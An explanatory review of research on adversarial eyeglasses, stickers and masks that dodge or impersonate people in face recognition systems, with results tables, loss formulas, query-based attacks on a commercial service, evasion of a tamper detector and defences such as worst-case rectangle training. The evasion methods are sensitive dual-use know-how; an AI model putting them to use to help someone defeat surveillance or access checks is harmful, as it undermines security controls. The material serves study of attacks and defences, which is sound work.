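For the physical test, Sharif, Bhagavatula and Bauer each took part in five photo sessions of 30 to 50 pictures. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The photographs from the first session, taken without glasses, were used to compute the frame designs. In the other four sessions they wore frames designed to dodge one of the two small recognisers or to impersonate a randomly chosen person on its list. Bauer, a 41-year-old man, was assigned to impersonate the actress Milla Jovovich.

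| Recogniser | Wearer | Images that dodged | Target | Images that impersonated | The same with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Mahmood Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | Sharif (larger frames) | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
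| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The last column counts an impersonation only if the recogniser gave the target a probability above a threshold, set at 0.85 for the ten-person recogniser and 0.90 for the larger one. With these thresholds, the recognisers still accepted about 92% of genuine images. Bauer's success rate as Jovovich fell by almost half, and the two weakest impersonations never succeeded. Sharif and colleagues suggest that a success rate of one in six might be enough to get through a door that allows unlimited attempts, but with a threshold those attempts would have failed.

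A threshold has the opposite effect on dodging. It could only have raised the dodging rates, because the wearer would escape if someone else ranked first or if nobody reached the threshold. Dodging also lowered the average probability that the recogniser gave the right person, from above 0.85 to 0.03 or less in five of the six cases and to 0.35 with Sharif's larger frames.

The percentages make the study look bigger than it is. Pictures taken in one session, in the same light and at the same distance, are very alike, so a 100% success rate over 40 pictures is closer to one success than to 40. In effect, three people made six attempts at dodging recognition and six at impersonation. All six dodging designs worked in most of their images, as did four of the six impersonations.

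The trial also did not photograph anyone in plain frames of the same shape as a control. All three wearers were recognisable with bare faces, but part of the effect may have come simply from wearing thick frames. The results against the ten-person recogniser are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

### The wearer who already wore glasses

The standard frames did not fool the ten-person recogniser in any of Sharif's images. On a second attempt, he fooled it in 80% of images with larger, more conspicuous frames that covered 10% of the image, or about 5,000 pixels. He also needed the larger frames to impersonate Clive Owen.

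Sharif and colleagues think the training photographs made it harder for Sharif to dodge recognition. He was the only one of the ten people on the list who wore glasses in them, so the recogniser may have learned to associate glasses with him. Any frames he wore would then count as evidence that he was Sharif, and the pattern would have to overcome that evidence as well as his face. Against the 143-person recogniser, standard frames let him dodge recognition in every image.

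This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it. They could have added photographs of the other nine people wearing glasses, retrained the recogniser, and tried the standard frames on Sharif again. The two recognisers differed in much more than the number of people wearing glasses, so comparing them doesn't show whether the explanation is correct.

Bhagavatula's target on the ten-person recogniser was Sharif, and she passed for him in 88% of her images. If the explanation is right, the recogniser associated glasses with Sharif, so any pair would have made it somewhat more likely to identify her as him. Without a plain-frame control, we can't say how much of the 88% is due to the pattern.

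The same wearer, in the same style of frames, fooled one recogniser but not another, so the choice of training photographs may affect how easy a model is to fool. An operator might therefore make such glasses less effective by training on more people who wear them. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, the same group (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) presented glasses that they describe as more robust and less conspicuous.

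### Queries to a commercial service

Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial online service whose recogniser they could not inspect. Customers uploaded photographs, and the service trained a recogniser on them, then returned the three most likely names for any new picture with a confidence score for each. The researchers uploaded the same photographs they had used for their ten-person recogniser. They tested the attack only on image files, without photographing anyone wearing the resulting glasses.

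Without the model's parameters they could not compute a gradient, so they used the answers to guide a search. Their program started with 25 randomly coloured pairs of glasses, submitted pictures with each, and rated the results by

$$\text{rank of target} \times \frac{\text{confidence in first name}}{\text{confidence in target}}$$

A lower value is better. A target in third place with a confidence of 10, behind a leader with 60, gives 3 × 60/10 = 18. A target in second place with 30, behind a leader with 50, gives 2 × 50/30, or about 3.3, and a target in first place gives 1. The program then moved every design towards the best ones found so far and submitted the new versions. If the target wasn't among the three names returned, the program couldn't tell which designs were closer to it, so it aimed first at a name that did appear, because the target might appear along the way.

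The researchers tried four pairs of people, two of them chosen to be difficult, and ran the search three times for each pair. All 12 runs succeeded, and the average number of queries ranged from 25 to 134 across the pairs. Face++ allowed 50,000 free queries a month, so even a far stricter limit would not have prevented the attack.

Sharif was the easiest target. A female colleague passed for him after an average of 25 queries. The search started with 25 random designs, so one of them probably worked straight away in every run. Face++ had learned from the same photographs, in which only Sharif wore glasses, so this result supports the idea that the recogniser associated glasses with him. Sharif and colleagues also mention that randomly coloured glasses immediately dodged Face++ on several images, which is another reason to test plain frames as a control.

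In this test the researchers didn't know the model, but they had supplied the training photographs and could see three names with scores for every picture. Someone walking past a police camera can't see the scores or try again.

### Street cameras and large galleries

Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a person in the street may control neither the light nor the distance to the camera, and they left such settings to future work. In *On Brightness Agnostic Adversarial Examples Against Face Recognition Systems* (2021), Singh, Momiyama and colleagues at the Japanese company NEC computed eyeglass patterns for four newer recognisers that they could inspect, then varied the brightness of the image files. Patterns from a standard method dodged recognition in only 42 to 63% of cases. Training the patterns on changing brightness raised this to between 53 and 78%, in a test that used the same kind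 of changes. Designers can therefore prepare for different light to some extent, but steady indoor lighting was probably one of the conditions that most helped the frames in the 2016 trial.

In *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022), Yang, Dong and colleagues criticise testing on a few volunteers in one place, because it makes studies impossible to compare. They used simulated 3D heads instead, which they could turn by up to 15 degrees and light from different sides. Glasses patterns computed against an ArcFace recogniser, using a standard method of allowing for camera variation, achieved impersonation in 99% of cases when only the light changed, and in 74% when the angle of the head changed too. The lower rate is still high for impersonation, but 15 degrees is a small turn for a pedestrian who doesn't know where the camera is.

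A flat printed pattern may also trigger the artefact check, which the 2016 recognisers didn't have. Wei and colleagues list this and a weaker effect on commercial systems as general limitations of flat accessories.

The lists of 10 and 143 people are tiny compared with real galleries. NIST's one-to-many results of September 2026 include galleries of about 640,000, 1.6 million and 3 million identities, according to Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*. A larger gallery should help people who are dodging and hinder impostors, because the operator usually has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms rare when there are more strangers to confuse. In a search without a threshold, the result depends on the wearer's rank among the candidates, but Sharif and colleagues give only the probability assigned to the right person.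 Even with a probability of 0.01, the wearer could rank second if the recogniser gives nearly all the rest to one wrong name.

Alert counts from street cameras can't show whether anyone evaded recognition, because a wanted person who does so raises no alert. Biometric Update's *Prove-it time for face biometrics providers as tech hits cross-sector mainstream* reports such counts from a three-month police trial in Western Australia, in which live face recognition scanned just over 900,000 faces and raised 209 alerts, eight of them false.

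### Later recognisers

Sharif and colleagues computed separate frames for each of their two small recognisers and tested each set of frames only on the recogniser it was made for. They could have learned something about lasting evasion by swapping the frames. Because the two recognisers shared 37 layers, this test of transfer would have been easy to pass, and failure would have been a bad sign.

Tong and colleagues later tested the same kind of frames on image files, against newer closed-set recognisers that could each identify 100 people. They varied what the pattern's designer knew about the model. The table shows the share of faces that evaded recognition. VGGFace is the kind of network that Sharif and colleagues used in 2016, and ArcFace101 is the deepest of the newer ones.

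| What the designer knew | VGGFace | FaceNet | ArcFace101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training photographs | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Architecture only | 70% | 90% | 26% |
| Training photographs only | 28% | 16% | 3% |
| Neither | 23% | 13% | 3% |

A designer with full knowledge of the model could fool the newer recognisers about as easily as the old one, so the 2016 weakness still existed in 2021, at least in models without special defences. But a designer who knew nothing about the model almost always failed against the best of the newer ones. The simulated heads gave a similar result for impersonation. When light and angle changed together, the patterns that Yang and colleagues had computed against ArcFace succeeded in only 7% of cases on CosFace and 12% on FaceNet. Their own improved method raised these rates to 20% and 32%.

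Tong and colleagues found open-set recognisers easier to dodge than closed-set ones when the attacker didn't know the model. Frames computed on other networks dodged the open-set version of VGGFace 79% of the time and FaceNet 54%. A likely reason is that an open-set match fails as soon as the similarity drops below the threshold, whereas in a closed set another person has to match better than the wearer. The 2016 tests used short fixed lists of people, and *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) did so again with the same frames and ten people. Such lists therefore don't necessarily exaggerate how well glasses dodge. However, Tong and colleagues compared each altered face with one stored photograph of the same person, not with a large gallery, and they didn't print their patterns or photograph anyone wearing them.

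## New glasses against recognisers retrained on glasses, 2018–2019

In an article submitted in April 2018 and published in June 2019, Mahmood Sharif and his team examined what would happen if a recogniser's operator responded to the glasses, which the 2016 tests had not shown. They first made their recognisers harder to fool, then designed new glasses against them with access to every parameter. They did not adapt the recognisers again in response to the new glasses.

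### Ordinary glasses in the training photographs

The team trained four closed-set recognisers, two for ten people and two for 143. In each pair, one used the VGG network from 2016 and the other used OpenFace, a compact network for phones and similar devices. OpenFace has 3.74 million parameters to VGG's 269 million and is less accurate, scoring 92.92% on Labeled Faces in the Wild against VGG's 98.95%.

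The researchers first tested whether ordinary glasses would fool the VGG recognisers. They pasted computer-generated frames that were not designed to mislead onto test photographs. The ten-person recogniser misidentified the wearer in 7.81% of cases and the 143-person one in 26.87%. The 2016 trial had no such control, although this one used only image files. The 143-person recogniser of 2016 had a very similar design, so plain frames probably caused some of its errors too.

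Sharif and colleagues suspected that some people never wore glasses in the training photographs. They therefore added two copies of every training photograph, each with generated glasses pasted on, and retrained the recognisers. After retraining, ordinary glasses fooled the VGG recognisers in at most 4.60% of cases, and adding more copies brought no further improvement.

Developers have reason to train recognisers on glasses even if nobody is trying to evade them. In *Face Synthesis for Eyeglass-Robust Face Recognition*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2018) noted that everyday glasses can significantly reduce accuracy. They fitted 3D models of glasses to photographs of faces, trained recognisers on the results, and got better recognition of people who wear glasses. An operator who only wants to recognise these people more reliably may therefore also make evasion harder, much as better face detectors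 made CV Dazzle ineffective as a side effect.

OpenFace was harder to improve. The team had to add an extra layer and use ten copies of each photograph for the small recogniser and 100 for the large one, and ordinary glasses still often worked:

| Recogniser | Accuracy | Fooled by ordinary glasses after retraining | Match threshold (probability) | Genuine images above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
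| VGG, 10 people | 100% | 3% | 0.92 | 100% |
| VGG, 143 people | 98% | 5% | 0.82 | 98% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 100% | 14% | 0.55 | 100% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 86% | 22% | 0.91 | 59% |

The large OpenFace recogniser is a poor test of any accessory because, with its threshold on, it rejects 41% of genuine images even without an attack.

### A detector for altered faces

The team's other defence was a separate network that flags altered images. They took its design from *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), by Metzen and colleagues, and used it only with VGG because nobody had proposed a version for networks like OpenFace.

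The detector is a small network that branches off a middle layer of the recogniser. It outputs a number, $p_{adv}$, between 0 and 1, for the probability that someone has altered the image to cause an error. To train it, the developer freezes the finished recogniser and makes one adversarial copy of every training image. Originals get the label $y=0$ and copies the label $y=1$. The training then minimises the cross-entropy

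$$-\,y \log p_{adv} - (1-y)\log(1-p_{adv})$$

For an altered image, the loss is about 0.11 when $p_{adv}$ is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

Sharif and colleagues trained the detector on 20 photographs of each of 170 people, along with an altered copy of each photograph. They then tested it on 20 other people. It flagged every altered image (100% recall) and no untouched ones (100% precision). But they acknowledge that other researchers had already evaded this design of detector by altering images in other ways.

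### A generator, a critic and a recogniser

In 2016 the computer had adjusted the pixels of one pattern at a time. The patterns worked but looked odd, and there is no formula for what ordinary glasses look like. Sharif and colleagues tried rules of thumb, such as starting from a plain colour and changing it gradually, or requiring the pattern to be symmetrical. These had limited success, partly because real frames aren't always symmetrical.

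They decided to have a network learn the look from examples instead. They collected 26,520 pictures through an image search, kept 8,340 that showed glasses on a white background, and transferred the colours and textures to one standard frame shape. They call the resulting method *adversarial generative nets*, or AGNs. It uses three networks:

- The *generator*, $G$, turns a list of 25 random numbers, $z$, into a picture of eyeglass frames.
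- The *discriminator*, $D$, is a critic of realism. It rates a picture from 0 for generated to 1 for real.
- The recogniser, $F$, is the one that the glasses have to fool. Its parameters stay fixed throughout.

Training adjusts the critic to maximise

$$\mathrm{Gain}_D = \sum_{g \in \text{real}} \lg D(g) + \sum_{z} \lg\big(1-D(G(z))\big)$$

This is highest when the critic gives every real design $g$ a 1 and every generated one a 0. The generator improves by making the critic wrong, so its training minimises

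$$\mathrm{Loss}_G = \sum_{z} \lg\big(1-D(G(z))\big)$$

These two networks alone would form an ordinary generative adversarial network, which produces realistic pictures. Sharif and colleagues added the recogniser to the generator's task, which then became to minimise

$$\mathrm{Loss}_G - \kappa \sum_{z} \mathrm{Loss}_F\big(x+G(z)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a photograph of the wearer, $x+G(z)$ is the same photograph with the glasses on, and $\kappa$ balances looks against effect. For dodging,

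$$\mathrm{Loss}_F = \sum_{i \neq x} F_{c_i} - F_{c_x}$$

where $F_{c_x}$ is the probability that the recogniser gives to the wearer and the other terms are the probabilities for everyone else. Because they all add up to 1, $\mathrm{Loss}_F$ equals 1 minus twice the wearer's probability. If the recogniser gives the wearer 0.9, $\mathrm{Loss}_F$ is −0.8. If the glasses bring that down to 0.05, it rises to 0.9. For impersonation, the formula rewards a high probability for the target instead.

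The program trains the critic and the generator in alternate rounds. In the generator's round, it computes one gradient for realism and another for fooling the recogniser, scales them to the same length, and takes a weighted average, with a quarter of the weight on realism. The team kept training short because longer runs produced frames that people would notice.

A trained generator can produce many different designs, so in principle a wearer whose glasses stop working could print a new design. But designs from one generator may share a weakness, and the team didn't test whether a recogniser trained on some of them would resist the rest.

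### Getting past the detector

Sharif and colleagues made the attack adaptive by including the detector in the generator's training, so that the frames had to get past the detector as well as fool the recogniser. On image files, the new glasses dodged both VGG recognisers in 100% of attempts, with or without the detector running. An attempt counted as dodging only if the probability assigned to the wearer's true identity fell below 0.01. Impersonation succeeded in 100% of attempts on the small recogniser and 90% on the large one.

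The article doesn't report how the detector performed against new glasses designed without taking it into account. That result would have shown whether keeping a detector secret helps an operator, as seems likely. The team also didn't test the detector on images of people wearing printed frames.

The glasses became slightly more conspicuous as a result. In an online study, 301 people each looked at 30 designs of the same shape, 15 real and 15 made to fool a recogniser, and judged whether each was real or made by an algorithm. They judged 61% of the real designs to be real. For the new glasses on image files, the share was 49% without the detector and 43% with it, compared with 31% for the 2016 method. However, the participants saw only flat pictures of frames, and a guard who sees glossy paper stuck to plastic on somebody's face has more to go on.

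The operator would naturally respond by training on the new glasses. Sharif and colleagues point out that their generator could supply the images, but they didn't try this with faces, and their recognisers had trained only on ordinary glasses. The usual form of adversarial training, on faint changes to the whole image, would probably not have been enough. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* reports that this training left accuracy below 40% against strong eyeglass attacks and lowered accuracy on unaltered faces by about 20 percentage points. The same paper also tests a stronger defence, which is to train on the most damaging patch a developer can find.

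### Three wearers again

For the physical trial, Sharif, Bauer and Bhagavatula posed under much the same conditions as in 2016. They wore 3D-printed glasses with the paper patterns attached to the front. Each attempt yielded about 75 video frames. In the 12 dodging attempts, one for each pairing of wearer and recogniser, the new glasses fooled the recogniser in an average of 97% of frames.

The team also reran the 2016 method, which averaged 67%. They used it to compute new patterns for the retrained recognisers and did not test glasses made in 2016, so the result doesn't show whether someone's existing pair would still work.

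The averages hide a large difference between the wearers. Each cell gives the share of frames dodged with the 2016 method, then with the new one:

| Wearer | VGG, 10 people | VGG, 143 people | OpenFace, 10 people | OpenFace, 143 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | 0%, then 100% | 0%, then 98% | 0%, then 81% | 36%, then 100% |
| Bauer | 98%, then 97% | 87%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% | 97%, then 97% |
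| Bhagavatula | 100%, then 96% | 82%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% | 99%, then 100% |

Nearly all the improvement came from Sharif, whose average rose from 9% to 95%. For the other two wearers, the 2016 method already averaged 95%, and the new one raised this to 99%. Retraining on ordinary glasses had therefore done little to stop the 2016 method for two of the three wearers.

Retraining the recogniser on glasses may have stopped Sharif from evading it. In 2016 he had dodged the 143-person VGG recogniser in every image, but in the later tests the same method failed in every frame. The team had also taken new photographs and trained new final layers, so retraining on glasses isn't the only possible reason.

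His results also cast doubt on the 2016 explanation that the ten-person recogniser had learned to associate glasses with him. In the retrained version, everyone on the list had training images with glasses, yet the old method still failed for him. A weaker association could have survived, because half of the images in each training batch were still the original photographs. Sharif and colleagues don't discuss this.

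Impersonation improved from 31% of frames to about 68%, but this figure is generous because the team picked another target at random when one proved too difficult, and in one case needed four. With the match thresholds on, four of the 12 impersonations failed in every frame.

### Head angle and lighting

The team used a statistical model to estimate how the angle of the head affected success. Against the VGG recognisers, each degree that the wearer turned sideways or tilted up or down multiplied the odds of success by 0.94. At ten degrees the odds were about 0.53 times what they were face-on, so a pattern that works in 97% of frontal frames would still work in about 94% of frames at that angle. Against OpenFace, tilting the head up or down by ten degrees multiplied the odds of success by 3.1.

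The wearers' heads moved through only about 13 degrees vertically and 17 degrees sideways, so we can't learn much from the trial about a camera high on a wall. Live systems often use lower cameras, though. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US forensic science organisation, gives the best camera height as 1.83 to 2.44 metres, to capture faces as close to frontal as possible. Against VGG, the glasses worked best when faces were close to frontal.

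Making the glasses work in different lighting took more preparation. The team measured how the printed colours changed as a lamp grew brighter, and fitted polynomials to predict the recorded colour at each light level. During training, the program used these to adjust the glasses' colours before pasting the glasses onto the wearer's photographs. With the resulting glasses, the wearer evaded recognition in 96% of frames at light levels from about 110 to 850 lux, roughly the range from a dim corridor to a bright shop.

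When the team left out this step, Sharif's average over the four recognisers fell from 88% to 40%, but this result comes from one wearer and four attempts (p = 0.06). The wearers also kept their heads still in the lighting tests, and outdoor daylight can be many times brighter than 850 lux.

### When two frames are enough

A person walking past a camera needs to go unrecognised in every frame. At a success rate of 97% over 75 frames, the recogniser still identifies the wearer in about two (0.03 × 75 = 2.25). OSAC says that live systems typically process 15 to 20 frames a second in fast-moving crowds, so 75 frames cover only four or five seconds of walking.

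Whether two frames are enough to trigger an alert depends on the system. In one arrangement that OSAC describes, a single image above the threshold is enough, but the system in the Ben-Gurion makeup trial required seven frames.

Under the single-frame rule, the wearer must fool the recogniser in all 75 frames. If frames were independent, a 97% chance of fooling it in each one would get the wearer through only 10% of the time (0.97 to the power of 75). The chance is higher in practice because neighbouring frames look alike, so failures cluster at certain head angles and more walks have none. In seven of the 12 walks in the 2019 trial, the recogniser did not identify the wearer in any frame, compared with three of 12 for the 2016 method. The new glasses therefore succeeded in 58% of walks, compared with 97% of frames, though 12 walks by three people are too few for a reliable rate.

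These counts assume that the system raises an alert whenever the right person comes first. It may also require the match to clear a threshold. If only one in three of the frames where the right person comes first clears it, then 1% of all frames can trigger an alert, and the same glasses give the wearer a 47% chance of getting through instead of 10%, again assuming independent frames. If only one in ten clears it, the chance is 80%.

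We can't tell from the article which case applies, because it reports only the average probability assigned to the right person, not the highest. Against the ten-person VGG recogniser, Bauer's average was 0.09 over 75 frames, which adds up to 6.75. Two of those frames could therefore have scored 0.95, above the threshold of 0.92.

Tests of police systems do record the highest score. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, used video of 401 volunteers who walked past police cameras nearly 4,000 times in total. It kept only the best-scoring match from each passage and measured how many passages produced a correct alert. As the threshold rose from 45 to 63 on the software's own scale, correct alerts fell from 93.8% of passages to 83.1%, and false alerts fell from 1.20% to none, against a watchlist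 of 180,000 images. Raising the threshold to spare innocent passers-by therefore means missing more wanted people, even those without special glasses, and makes evasion easier.

Counting frames is still common in research on evasion. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025), which tests recognisers that use near-infrared images, reports the share of successful frames in a 35-second video. We can't infer from such a figure how many people would get past a camera.

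### Other recognisers and other wearers

All the results so far come from glasses computed for the recogniser that they had to fool. Sharif and colleagues also tested their glasses on the other architecture, without having designed them to transfer. The physical figures count only frames that had already fooled the original recogniser:

| Glasses computed on | Tested on | Image files | Video of wearers |
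|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | OpenFace, 10 people | 63% | 44% |
| VGG, 143 people | OpenFace, 143 people | 88% | 52% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | VGG, 10 people | 10% | 28% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | VGG, 143 people | 12% | 20% |

Glasses designed to fool VGG worked much better against OpenFace than glasses designed for OpenFace did against VGG. This must be partly because OpenFace is easy to fool, since even ordinary glasses fooled it in 14% and 22% of cases. Transfer from OpenFace to VGG is more relevant to someone who has only a weak model to practise on and faces a stronger one in the street. In that direction, the glasses failed in at least 72% of frames. Later projects, such as *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), made transfer an explicit aim.

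The team also tried to make universal glasses. A single generator trained on many people produced conspicuous patterns, so they sorted people into groups of ten with similar faces and trained a generator for each group. Using images of 100 of the 143 people, they produced a set of ten pairs. On image files, 92% of the remaining people could use the set to dodge the VGG recogniser, and 94% could use it to dodge OpenFace.

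In these figures, a person counts as protected if at least one of the ten pairs works for them. If each pair worked for just 22% of people, independently of the others, 92% would still count as protected (1 − 0.78 to the power of 10). The team chose the ten pairs from 100 candidates according to how often they fooled the recogniser on the test images, which makes the result look better than it would on fresh photographs. The recogniser had only 143 people to choose from.

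The set made to fool VGG also fooled OpenFace in 82% of cases, while the set made to fool OpenFace fooled VGG in 26%. The universal designs were more conspicuous than those made for one wearer, as participants judged 38% of them to be real, against 52% of the others. A buyer's main difficulty would be choosing which of the ten pairs to wear, because they would have to try them on the recogniser they want to evade, or on one very like it.

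## Recognisers trained to resist any worn patch

In 2019 Sharif and colleagues retrained their recognisers on ordinary glasses, which did little to stop patterns computed to fool them. An operator can go further and train the recogniser on such patterns, but nobody knows what the next accessory will look like. Tong Wu, Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Washington University in St. Louis therefore looked for training that would work against any small object on a face, whatever its shape. They describe it in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*.

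### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training makes a recogniser's loss small on the training photographs as they are. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the most damaging version of each photograph:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a photograph from the training set $D$, $y$ is the correct identity, $\delta$ is an alteration no larger than $\epsilon$, $f$ is the recogniser with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss. The maximum is the loss under the worst alteration of each photograph, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the photographs, and the minimum is taken over the parameters to make that average as small as possible.

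Suppose one set of parameters gives an average loss of 0.2 on untouched photographs and 5 on the worst alterations, while another gives 0.4 and 1. Ordinary training favours the first set and adversarial training the second. The second makes the recogniser harder to fool but a little worse on untouched photographs, a trade-off that recurs in most of the results below.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and pulls back any pixel that passes the limit. They then adjust the parameters, which changes the worst alteration, so they have to compute a new one each round. The ordinary glasses of 2019, by contrast, stayed the same throughout training.

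### Why training on faint changes fails against glasses

In the usual version, the alteration may change every pixel, but each only slightly. Wu and his team trained recognisers this way with limits of 4 and 8 colour levels out of 255. With a limit of 16, training made no progress unless they raised the limit in stages.

They used the same type of VGG network as the 2016 study, with a list of ten people, and pasted the 2016 frames onto the test images. They computed dodging patterns for each recogniser with full access to its parameters. Even the best recogniser correctly identified fewer than 40% of faces under a strong attack and fewer than 70% of unaltered faces. The paper describes the drop in accuracy on unaltered faces as about 20%, but the ordinary network had scored 98.94%, so the loss was about 29 percentage points or more.

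The training did work against the kind of change it used. One recogniser, trained in stages on changes of up to 16 levels, correctly identified 73.62% of faces after changes of up to 8 levels across the whole image, while the ordinary network identified none.

Glasses can change a small part of the image by a large amount. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every pixel by 8 levels adds up to about 401,000 levels. Changing only the 6.5% of pixels under the frames by 123 levels each gives the same total, and a pattern on glasses can change a pixel by even more. A recogniser trained on small changes to every pixel has not been trained on these larger, concentrated changes.

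Wu and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c P\big(f(x+\sigma)=c\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise and $c$ is a person on the list. With 1,000 noisy copies of each image, accuracy fell below 20% even against fairly weak patterns on glasses, and often to nearly zero against strong ones. A bold pattern probably stays visible through the noise in most copies.

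### Worst-case rectangles

The researchers then changed the alteration used in training to a single rectangle on each photograph. They placed it where it would most disrupt recognition and allowed large colour changes inside it. For faces, the rectangle measured 100 by 50 or 70 by 70 pixels, about a tenth of the image.

Searching for the worst position and the worst colours together would take too long, so the program searches for them in turn. It first slides a plain grey rectangle across the image, five pixels at a time, and records where the loss is highest. It then keeps that position and uses 30 or 50 steps of PGD to compute the pattern inside. The result isn't necessarily the worst possible rectangle, because a patterned rectangle may raise the loss most in a different position from a grey one.

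A 100-by-50 rectangle has 875 possible positions inside the image, and the recogniser has to run once for each. A faster version computes the gradient once, adds up its squared values inside each possible rectangle, and tests only the 30 positions with the highest totals. Recognisers trained with the faster version were slightly less resistant to glasses.

Training on rectangles can help against glasses because both make a strong change in a small area. The recogniser has to rely on the whole face to keep the loss low wherever the rectangle lands. In the paper's examples, the program put rectangles over the upper lip and over the eyes, where glasses sit. The rectangle's exact shape made little difference if its area stayed about the same.

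The paper shows the result against glasses as a graph, on which the rectangle-trained recognisers do far better than the others. For stickers it gives figures. The stickers carried a pattern meant to make anyone look like one chosen person, and the program put them in random positions. The table shows the percentage of faces identified correctly:

| Training | No sticker | 5% of image | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
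|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Faint changes, in stages | 94.2 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 28.9 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.8 | 62.0 | 36.3 | 33.8 | 24.7 | 16.0 |
| Rectangles, 100 by 50 pixels | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |

Training on rectangles did not reduce accuracy on bare faces here, but it only worked against stickers up to a certain size. A recogniser trained on rectangles covering a tenth of the image failed on most faces when the sticker covered a quarter of it.

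These stickers are also an easier test than glasses computed for one wearer, because a single pattern had to work for everybody in any position. All the tests used image files and a list of ten people.

### Which accessories get past the defence

Two of the three researchers, Tong and Vorobeychik, later tested the defence on more recognisers and more accessories in their 2021 project FaceSec. Besides glasses, Tong and colleagues tried stickers on the cheeks and forehead, which covered about 20% of the image, and face masks with a 16-by-8 grid of coloured blocks. They made the blocks large because coarse fabric can't hold fine detail.

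They first measured what a designer needs to know to fool a recogniser that lacks the defence. Knowing the architecture helps much more than having the training photographs, as the earlier figures for glasses showed. The gap was widest for stickers against FaceNet. The stickers succeeded 92% of the time when the designer knew only the architecture, and 1% when the designer had only the training photographs.

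This comparison probably exaggerates the importance of architecture. Tong and colleagues built their recognisers by adding a final layer to public networks and training them further, so a designer who knew the architecture would probably have started from the same public network, with nearly the same parameters as the target. A designer without the training photographs still had other photographs of the same 100 people, from the same collection. Even so, an operator who uses a well-known public model makes evasion easier.

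The researchers then retrained all five recognisers on rectangles and tested dodging again. The retrained VGG recogniser still identified more than 70% of the faces with glasses or stickers. But dodging with masks succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five recognisers. On the fifth, FaceNet, the training cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24% but helped considerably less against glasses and stickers.

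Masks may do well against this training because they cover more of the face than the rectangles did, which would fit the results for large stickers. Size can't explain the FaceNet results, though, because there the training worked best against the largest accessory. An operator therefore can't assume that a defence tested on glasses with one recogniser will work on masks, or on glasses with a different recogniser.

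Masks also did better than glasses when one pattern had to work for several people. Tong and colleagues computed one pattern for each group of 20 faces, using recognisers without the defence. The glasses fooled the three ArcFace recognisers in 2 to 8% of cases, and the masks in 67 to 72%. These tests used the same faces as the computation, so the patterns would probably work less often for other people.

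### Near-infrared glasses

Nobody had tested the rectangle defence on a person wearing printed glasses until 2023, when Amit Cohen and Mahmood Sharif of Tel Aviv University did so with near-infrared cameras. These cameras use light just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum, so they work in the dark, and they are found in phones and access gates. The researchers wanted to know whether the simpler greyscale images would make recognisers harder to fool.

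Cohen and Sharif's *Accessorize in the Dark* reports on six recognisers, each of which compared a near-infrared image with a gallery of ordinary photographs and named the person with the highest cosine similarity, without a match threshold. The main gallery held 358 people from a public collection plus three volunteers. Cohen and Sharif made the defended recogniser by training LightCNN-DVG, the most accurate of the networks, on worst-case rectangles for ten rounds, following Wu and colleagues' method.

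They recomputed the glasses against the defended recogniser with full access to its parameters, so this was an adaptive attack. For dodging, the program looked for the pattern $\delta$ that maximises

$$-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),G_{\text{wearer}}\big)+\max_{c\neq \text{wearer}}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),G_c\big)$$

where $G_c$ is the embedding of person $c$'s gallery photograph. The first term lowers the wearer's similarity to their own photograph. The second raises the similarity to whichever other person is already closest, and that person can change from one step to the next.

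For impersonation, the program raised the similarity to one chosen person and added a penalty for everyone else in the gallery whose score exceeded the target's or came within 0.2 of it. On image files, adding the penalty raised the success rate against the undefended LightCNN-DVG from 84.37% to 91.01%.

Cohen and Sharif printed the patterns in shades of grey that a near-infrared camera could record faithfully, and attached them to 3D-printed frames. The frames carried a computed pattern, unlike lenses that only block infrared light. The three volunteers wore them in a dark room lit by infrared lamps, and the researchers took ten images per attempt:

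| Recogniser | Dodging, image files | Dodging, worn | Impersonation, image files | Impersonation, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended LightCNN-DVG | 100% | 100% | 91.01% | 96.66% |
| The same, trained on rectangles | 100% | 96.66% | 52.66% | 36.66% |

The defence therefore failed to stop dodging, but it hindered impersonation. The 36.66% impersonation success rate represents 11 of 30 images. One volunteer passed for their target in all ten images, another in one and the third in none. Chance may account for some of the fall in impersonation, because one impersonation also failed in all ten images on an undefended recogniser with a smaller gallery. The fall on image files is more convincing because it comes from ten runs of 1,024 images each.

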